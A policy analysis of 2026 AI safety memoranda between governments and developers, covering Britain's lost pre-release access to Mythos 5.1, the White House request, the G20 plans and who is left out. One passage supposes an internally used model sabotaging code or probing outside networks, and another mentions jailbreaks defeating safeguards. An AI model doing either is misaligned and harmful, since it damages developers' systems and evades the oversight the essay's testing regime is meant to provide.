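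Evidence of joint work would not settle whether a memorandum had made a difference either. Britain and Australia ran hacking tests together in the Network's third exercise in 2025, almost a year before they signed their memorandum, so another joint test published in 2027 might have happened without it. Better evidence would be something that depended on the memorandum's terms, such as an Australian engineer working at the British institute on a placement it arranged.

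British prime minister Andy Burnham may have made the value of these agreements even harder to isolate. On 30 November 2026 he said he was opening up the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. He did not limit the offer to governments that had signed an agreement. If Kenya can get the same help as Australia by asking, the main benefit of Australia's memorandum is any priority it gives Australia over other countries.

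### How Britain lost early access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute found further improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Security experts cited the work widely.

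In June, the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, and it later restored access at home first. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were allowed to use Mythos 5 in late June.

Anthropic launched the next version on 1 September under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 went on general release, while Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work on cybersecurity and the life sciences, went only to approved users.

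ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the British institute while giving it to similar American organisations. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Unnamed British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

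The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, in a letter that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships let it test "a range of models" representing jumps in capability across the industry. This was a fair defence, but he did not claim that the institute could test every model.

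After losing access to Mythos 5.1, British testers could presumably still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer. But if Fable refuses to help with an attack, a tester learns that the safeguard worked and little about how far the model could have got without it. What the model can do without the safeguard matters if a spy agency steals it or a criminal finds a good jailbreak. Anything the British discovered after 1 September came too late for Anthropic to fix before launch.

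### The White House request

The dispute became diplomatic around 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* notes that the two companies had released several models two days earlier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

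Only unnamed sources have confirmed the request. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, attributes it to a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior US official. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and the companies. Three unnamed sources, from both governments and possibly from industry, are reasonably strong support for the story, but the exact wording of the request remains unknown.

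The senior US official's first reason was that Washington wanted time to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The second was that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier ...".

The first reason makes sense if the model can find unpatched software flaws, since a partner might leak the model or a list of those flaws. But the British were already testing models like this, and a flaw in widely used software endangers hospitals in Leeds as much as those in Ohio. Letting both governments examine the model at the same time would have secured both sets of hospitals faster.

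The second reason does not fit easily with how GPT-6 Astra had just been tested. If American testers always went first, they must have finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it before its release in the first days of September. They may have done so, or the policy may have been newer or less consistently applied than the official suggested.

Either way, going second is a problem when time is short. If a developer gives outside testers three weeks before a launch and the American review takes two, the British have one. The wait could also be long if the main American testing body did the reviews, because its budget is small. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), that body, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of what the British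 institute gets. American intelligence agencies could have done some of the reviewing, though.

It is unclear whether the request led to the loss of access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did, while Mint says only that Anthropic "appears to have followed" it. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The best evidence is Anthropic's launch announcement, which said the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. A company withholding the model for purely commercial reasons would have had little need to coordinate. So the White House was probably involved, but possibly through a separate decision about Mythos 5.1.

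### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Reuters added, in a report carried by the Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the substance in a speech in London the next day. He said Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so by choosing the word "retain", Narayan could announce a success without admitting to the setback.

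He also named only one model as under evaluation, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement therefore does not establish that the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. His remark that the institute would be able to test "the latest generation of models" suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's were included, but he did not list them.

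All accounts of why Washington changed its mind come from the British side or the press. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

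### Would a binding agreement have helped?

A treaty with the same terms as the 2024 memorandum would have left the White House just as free to make its request that American companies wait before giving models to British testers. In the published terms, the two governments agreed to share information and work on tests together, but not that the companies would provide models or that Washington would refrain from asking them to wait. The terms therefore do not support the conclusion that the memorandum failed because it was not binding.

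A treaty that guaranteed access would have been more useful, since Britain could at least have complained of a breach. But the United States would almost certainly have insisted on an exception for national security, as governments do in trade treaties, and national security was the reason the official gave. Britain might still have won in arbitration, but only after two years, when Mythos 5.1 would have been obsolete.

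The White House's request was apparently not legally binding. Politico described the companies as having to choose between refusing the British institute and displeasing the administration. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, it gave an informal request from Washington more weight than its long-standing arrangement with the institute. The reason would be Washington's power to restrict what Anthropic exports, which London lacks, rather than any difference in legal form.

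The episode also offers some support for defenders of the memoranda. Britain had an institute worth sharing models with, officials who knew whom to call and a record of joint testing, and the reported ban ended within about three weeks of becoming public. A government with none of these might have waited much longer. The memorandum may have contributed to those relationships, although neither Narayan nor the reports of his lobbying credited it. But the agreement did not prevent the British from being locked out of Mythos 5.1 for at least the first few weeks in which attackers could have been trying to get hold of it.

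The dispute is not evidence that the two institutes stopped talking. American testers might have briefed their British colleagues on Mythos 5.1 throughout September. Neither government has said that they did, but both would have had reasons to keep such briefings secret.

### The letter of 29 November

Access to models just before release may matter less than it used to. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. The institute warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that it had no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also said AI could become able to improve itself without human involvement, though it was highly uncertain how this would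 go.

According to a Russian summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers may therefore learn what these models can do long after the developer does.

Suppose a company finishes a model in early January, uses it internally to design the next one, and plans to launch it in June. British testers who receive it in mid-May count as having pre-release access. But by then the model has been running for more than four months, and if it has been sabotaging code or probing outside networks, the harm has already been done. Access from the time the company starts using the model would be far more valuable, but none of the published memoranda between governments provides for it.

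The institute drew partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic for the letter, so it still had a working relationship with Anthropic in the autumn. The institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks for how companies monitor frontier models and how open they are about automated research. These might address the problem of internal use if companies agree to follow them.

### Agreements with developers

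A government can also go straight to the companies, as the American institute did in August 2024. Australia took this route on 1 April 2026, when Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a memorandum. The text published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources covers a good deal besides safety. The two sides intend to work together on:

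- technical exchanges with bodies such as the Australian institute, to build a shared understanding of what AI can do and the risks it poses
- research with Australian universities, including on AI safety
- the effect of AI on the economy, using Anthropic's own data
- energy supply and data centres
- start-ups, skills training and the use of AI in the public service

The memorandum between Australia and Anthropic has no legal effect, gives Anthropic no advantage in government purchasing and does not commit either side to anything further. It also contains no promise to let Australia test a model before or after release. "Technical exchanges" could include testing, but the term could also mean only a quarterly video call. The American memoranda of 2024 were just as unenforceable, but they were much more specific about what the companies would hand over.

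Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the same month that it signed a memorandum with Australia, but Britain was the only foreign government to receive the model for safety testing. Australia's institute would not open until June and had nobody to run the tests, so this does not mean Anthropic treated Australia badly. It does suggest that early access depends more on having a team that can find something useful within days than on signing a memorandum.

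A deal with a developer and a deal with another government also provide different things, even when both cover the same model.

| | Access from the developer | Findings from another government |
|---|---|---|
| **What arrives** | The model itself, usually through a secure connection | A report, a score or a warning |
| **Who chooses the tests** | The receiving government's testers, within agreed limits | The other government's testers |
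| **Checking the result** | Testers can read the transcripts and run the test again | Difficult without the model or the full logs |
| **What it requires** | Skilled staff and computing power | Someone able to understand the findings |
| **Who can block it** | The developer, or the government it answers to | The other government, or a developer whose contract restricts sharing |

Suppose Australia wants to know whether a new model could break into the software that runs its hospitals. If the developer gave Australian testers access to the model, they could build a copy of that software and have the model attack it. If they had to rely on British findings, they might learn that the model solved 60 out of 100 general hacking tasks. They would then have reason to worry but would not know which hospitals to protect first. However, using the British findings would require almost no resources,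 whereas running its own tests would require engineers Australia's small institute may not have.

Ideally a government would have both access to a model and a partner's test results, so that it could still learn something if one failed. In June 2024, the American institute had no model but did have Britain's results. Britain's position in September 2026 was weaker than it looked, because both of its routes to Mythos 5.1 depended on the US government. If the White House did not want British testers to have the model, it could also have told American testers not to share their findings.

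## Do the memoranda help or displace wider cooperation?

On 22 September 2026, two days before the White House request became public, Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work with the United States on AI to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). He also said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek AI principles that every country could share. He evidently thought he could do both. Two-country deals could still displace wider cooperation, because ministers have limited attention and institutes have limited staff. A government that gets what it needs from a few partners also has less reason to bargain with everyone else.

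### The same governments are in most of the groups

If the memoranda simply displaced wider cooperation, the governments that signed them would tend to stay out of larger efforts. Mostly they have not.

| Party | Memoranda with | The Network (July 2026) | Call for Control (launch, 21 September 2026) | UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia** | Canada, UK | Member | Signed | Part of the 2025 consensus |
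| **Canada** | Australia, UK | Member | Signed | Part of the 2025 consensus |
| **Norway** | UK | Not a member | Signed and co-launched | Part of the 2025 consensus |
| **UK** | Australia, Canada, Norway, US | Member and coordinator | Not listed | Part of the 2025 consensus |
| **US** | UK | Member | Not listed | Part of the 2025 consensus, but voted against the panel's members in 2026 |

The last column is the least informative because every state in the table belongs to the UN. Sweden Abroad's *Joint Nordic Statement* (2025) also records that Norway joined the other Nordic countries in offering "full support" when negotiations on the panel and Dialogue began.

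Britain's absence from the Call, which Hindustan Times reported at the launch, is the most obvious exception. But Burnham announced his G20 plan the next day, so the absence hardly shows indifference. He may have wanted to look neutral before asking Washington and Beijing to accept a different text, though the government does not seem to have given a reason.

Three of the five parties to the memoranda (60%) signed the Call at its launch, compared with 17 of the other 188 UN members (9%). At first glance, this comparison is favorable to the memoranda.

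Most of those 188 have no institute and few AI specialists, however, so they are a poor comparison. The nine countries in the Network (leaving aside the EU) are more alike. Two of the four with a memorandum signed the Call, and so did two of the five without one. If South Korea also counts as a party to a memorandum, because of its July agreement with Canada, the figures become two of five with a memorandum and two of four without. Among these nine, then, countries with a memorandum signed at about the same rate as those without, and which group's rate was slightly higher depends on how South Korea is classified.

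The overlap therefore suggests that memoranda do not simply displace wider cooperation, because signing one did not stop Australia, Canada or Norway from backing the Call. But it does not show that the memoranda helped, since governments that worry about AI and have enough diplomats will join most initiatives open to them. Endorsing a declaration also takes little effort, so a government could sign one while moving its best engineers to bilateral work.

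Canada agreed to work with Norway and Finland on AI before it joined them in the Call, but this order of events does not show whether the bilateral agreements helped. Canada reached its agreement with Norway in February 2026 and with Finland on 14 April, when the two countries said they would explore collaboration on frontier models, according to the AI Governance Tracker. The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call that September, and Mark Carney signed it. The earlier talks may have built trust, or the three governments may already have agreed about AI.

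Governments may also turn to two-country deals because a wider forum has stalled. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, describe how G7 leaders meeting in Alberta in June 2025 mostly left out frontier safety and focused on growth and adoption. Britain and Canada announced a partnership between their institutes at the same time. G7 leaders may have lost interest in safety before the two countries made this deal, so the deal may not have displaced wider cooperation.

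### What economists found in trade

Trade economists have debated a similar question since the early 1990s, when Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade deals were "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for freer world trade. The effects of trade deals are easier to study than those of AI safety memoranda because tariffs are numerical and each country has thousands of them.

In *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (2006), Nuno Limão examined the tariff cuts that the United States agreed to make for its trading partners in general during the Uruguay Round of 1986–94. He compared goods that some partners could already sell to the United States at reduced tariffs with goods that had no such preference, allowing for other differences between them. The United States had made smaller general cuts on the goods its preferred partners sold,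 so the preferential deals had held back wider liberalisation.

A trade preference is worth less once everyone has it, which probably explains the result. Suppose the United States charges a 10% tariff on shirts from everywhere except one Caribbean country, whose shirts enter duty-free in return for help with drug enforcement. If the United States cuts the general tariff to 4%, the Caribbean exporters' advantage falls from 10 percentage points to 4 and their government has less reason to help, so the United States keeps the general tariff high.

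Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas found the opposite in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Toward Nonmembers?* (2008). They followed tariffs in ten Latin American countries, industry by industry, from 1990 to 2001. When a country lowered a tariff for a preferred partner, it tended to lower the tariff for outsiders in the same industry afterwards. The effect was larger when the partner was an important supplier. It did not appear in customs unions, whose members share one external tariff and cannot easily cut it alone.

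The likely reason here is that a tariff preference can waste money. Suppose a Peruvian factory can buy a machine from Germany for $100 or from Brazil for $106, and Peru charges a 10% tariff on everything except Brazilian goods. The German machine costs the factory $110, so it buys the Brazilian one. Peru as a whole loses $6, because the tariff on the German machine would have gone to Peru's own treasury. If Peru cuts its general tariff to 5%, the German machine costs $105, so the factory buys it and the waste ends.

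Both studies can be right. American tariffs were already low, so preferences caused little waste, and the United States could offer them in exchange for cooperation on other subjects. Latin American tariffs were higher, so preferences caused more waste, which gave governments more reason to lower tariffs for all countries.

Neither explanation applies well to AI safety. The memoranda grant no tariff preferences for the parties to protect. A British test for hacking ability loses no value when Japan also adopts it, and it usually becomes more useful because more results are comparable. Australia's memorandum with Britain also does not make it more expensive for Australia to use a Japanese test.

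Early access to unreleased models is the closest thing AI has to a trade preference. If the United States let a few allies test models before release in return for help on other issues, offering the same access to thirty countries would weaken its bargaining position. None of the published memoranda grants this access. Mutual recognition of tests could also discourage wider cooperation, since developers whose tests counted in two countries might lobby against extending the arrangement to their competitors.

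Limão also had thousands of products to compare. With five agreements and a handful of wider efforts, nobody could repeat his design for AI.

### Competition for staff

The memoranda do take up staff time. Suppose an institute has five engineers for international work and each memorandum takes half of one engineer's year. Two memoranda then take up a fifth of that capacity. The Network loses nothing if the engineers use that time to develop a test and share it with the Network, but it loses a fifth of what the country could have contributed if they write a confidential report for one partner.

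Britain is a useful case because it is the most active signatory. It became the Network's coordinator after the San Diego meeting of December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It then signed three of the four agreements of 2026, and the Network still finished its first guidance for evaluators that July. The bilateral work therefore did not stop the Network, but it may have slowed it. Outsiders cannot tell without staff records from the institutes.

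The United States fits the displacement theory better, since it seems to have left the Network's joint tests after the first exercise but kept working with British testers. However, a new administration with different priorities took office in January 2025, just as the second exercise was getting under way, and that is a simpler explanation than a shortage of engineers.

There is some evidence that the memoranda helped wider cooperation. The US–UK and UK–Canada agreements came a few months before the Network, which the British and Canadian ministers had promised to help build. However, a larger group of governments backed the idea of a network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so it would probably have gone ahead without the agreements.

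The Cabinet Office presented the UK–Canada renewal of October 2026 as the "next step" in a series of actions on global AI security. It listed Burnham's G20 pledge, Carney's signature on the Call and the ministers' meeting that Evan Solomon convened in September. This shows how the two governments want the renewal to be seen, but a joint British–Canadian proposal to the G20 would be much better evidence that the renewal helps wider cooperation.

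### The UN panel and Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence, and governments discuss it at the Dialogue. Neither can regulate a company or inspect a model.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from the same country. Their job is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and to report every year without telling governments which policies to adopt. The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research and does little of its own.

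The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States objected that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role, which is consistent with what Trump told the Assembly that September.

The panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, according to Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). Its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, followed on 21 September, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in the second week of July, and its next meeting is due in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments do not have to negotiate a text line by line. The meetings are easier to hold as a result, but governments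 can also ignore the results more easily.

Neither body has a formal link to the institutes, beyond the invitation from Guterres that Asianet Newsable reported. Rebecca Finlay runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the Geneva session on safe and trustworthy AI. She wants to connect the panel with the Network so that people from many more countries help decide what evaluators measure and how.

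Her proposal makes sense because the panel does not run tests and has to rely on what others publish. That reliance also means the memoranda could harm wider cooperation. If Britain and Canada exchange a serious finding through Five Eyes channels, the panel's 40 scientists cannot cite it, and their next report may understate the evidence to 193 governments. The two countries might have kept the finding secret even without a memorandum, but they could reduce the problem by agreeing to publish a version with the dangerous details removed.

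Finlay's model for global cooperation is the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that governments agreed to create at a 1944 conference to set common rules for flying. Its history also shows that bilateral deals can survive alongside a global body. The conference failed to agree on who could fly which routes, so governments settled those rights in pairs, beginning with a widely copied agreement between Britain and the United States in 1946. The two systems coexist because they cover different matters. The division of labour is less clear for AI, because the memoranda cover test methods, which are also the Network's main work.

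### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham promised the UN "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He cited the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent, saying that the G20 set up small working groups, which agreed on principles that each country then carried out at home.

He explained the principles to a committee of MPs on 30 November. Humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the labs. AI should also serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

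Burnham wants governments to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain's institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026. Leaders would then agree the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But Burnham also told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

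*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said at the start of September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 talks in North Carolina produced a common text, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The United States will evidently sign some G20 texts on technology, so shared principles are a more realistic aim than a new institution.

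British officials seem to have reached the same conclusion. Enikos.gr describes a two-stage plan in which governments would first agree on technical standards, with companies largely policing their own compliance, and a formal agreement on regulation would come later. People involved expected the United States, China or both to resist the second stage. They also expected little progress in Miami, where the Americans had planned no separate session on technology and the war in Ukraine was likely to dominate. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, said officials usually decide a summit's goals at meetings between December and March.

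British reactions were mixed. Liz Kendall, the former technology secretary, called Burnham's appearance very important. A Labour MP told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought the four principles needed much more work.

Australia's prime minister wanted the United States and China to agree to a pact similar to a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, according to Information Age. Norway's prime minister hoped Britain's presidency would take up the institution proposed in the Call.

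Companies have been more welcoming to a looser text, King Charles's Dumfries House Principles, which are easy to endorse because they are not meant to shape regulation. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle, that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

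The National also reports that Britain wants a "coalition of the willing". The G20 works by consensus, so one large member can block a text. With a coalition, Britain could go ahead with the governments that agreed if Washington or Beijing refused. Australia and Canada would be obvious first members, and their officials already know the British testers. If such a coalition formed, the memoranda would have helped wider cooperation fairly directly. But a coalition without the United States and China would be another agreement among middle powers, with the same lack of power over the companies that build the models.

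### Who is left out

The gaps are easiest to see by region. The table covers the Call's signatories at its launch and the five main agreements between governments.

| Region | Known institutes | In the Network | Party to one of the five agreements | Signed the Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Africa** | None known to run its own model tests | 1 (Kenya) | 0 | 2 (Kenya, South Africa) |
| **Asia** | Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India | 3 (Japan, South Korea, Singapore) | 0 | 2 (Kazakhstan, Singapore) |
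| **Latin America and the Caribbean** | None known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Middle East and Türkiye** | None known | 0 | 0 | 3 (Bahrain, Türkiye, UAE) |
| **Europe** | UK, France, the EU's AI Office | 3 (UK, France, EU) | 2 (UK, Norway) | 11 countries and the European Commission |
| **North America** | US, Canada | 2 | 2 | 1 (Canada) |
| **Oceania** | Australia | 1 | 1 | 1 (Australia) |

All five parties to the main agreements are rich countries, and Kenya is the only Network member that is not. Of the 87 states in Africa (54) and Latin America and the Caribbean (33), 86 are outside both the main agreements and the Network. Counting agreements beyond the main ones improves Asia's coverage slightly, since South Korea has one with Canada, and both South Korea and Japan have technology deals with the United States.

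Many countries' exclusion from international AI governance predates the memoranda. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries, including Britain, Canada and the United States, had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. The memoranda have given a few well-connected governments another way to cooperate, and cancelling them would not bring any of the 118 into wider cooperation.

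Governments in these regions have mostly asked for the UN to have a larger role. The leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China, India, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia, called for an inclusive process with the UN at its core when they met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said AI should not become the privilege of a few countries. China has its own reasons for favouring the UN, where it has many allies, but Brazil and Ethiopia would want a vote even without Chinese encouragement.

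Governments also have different priorities for AI. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion African AI fund for needs such as computing power and skills. Signatories of a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit that February included Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, India and Indonesia (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Britain and the United States declined to sign. A government with few data centres may reasonably consider lack of access to AI more urgent than loss of control over it, although countries without an AI safety institute would also be exposed to an AI agent that attacks hospital networks.

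Researchers who study these regions doubt that participation alone is enough. In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Marie-Therese Png warned of a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include people from the global South while the harms to them continue. Kenya is a mild example, since it took part in the Network's exercises but apparently never ran a model. Letting Kenyan testers run an open-weight model in the next exercise would require only some rented computing power and training.

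Finlay mentions a Global South State of AI Safety report that had not yet been published in July 2026. It could help the UN panel by setting out which risks, such as fraud in languages that models handle badly, matter most in places the institutes rarely test for.

The G20 would include more countries than another memorandum could. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico are members, which would give Latin America the representation it lacks in the Network, and the African Union has had a seat since 2023. But hosts have some control over who attends. Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit. Kenya, Norway and Singapore are not members in their own right, so they can send national delegations to Manchester only if Britain invites them.
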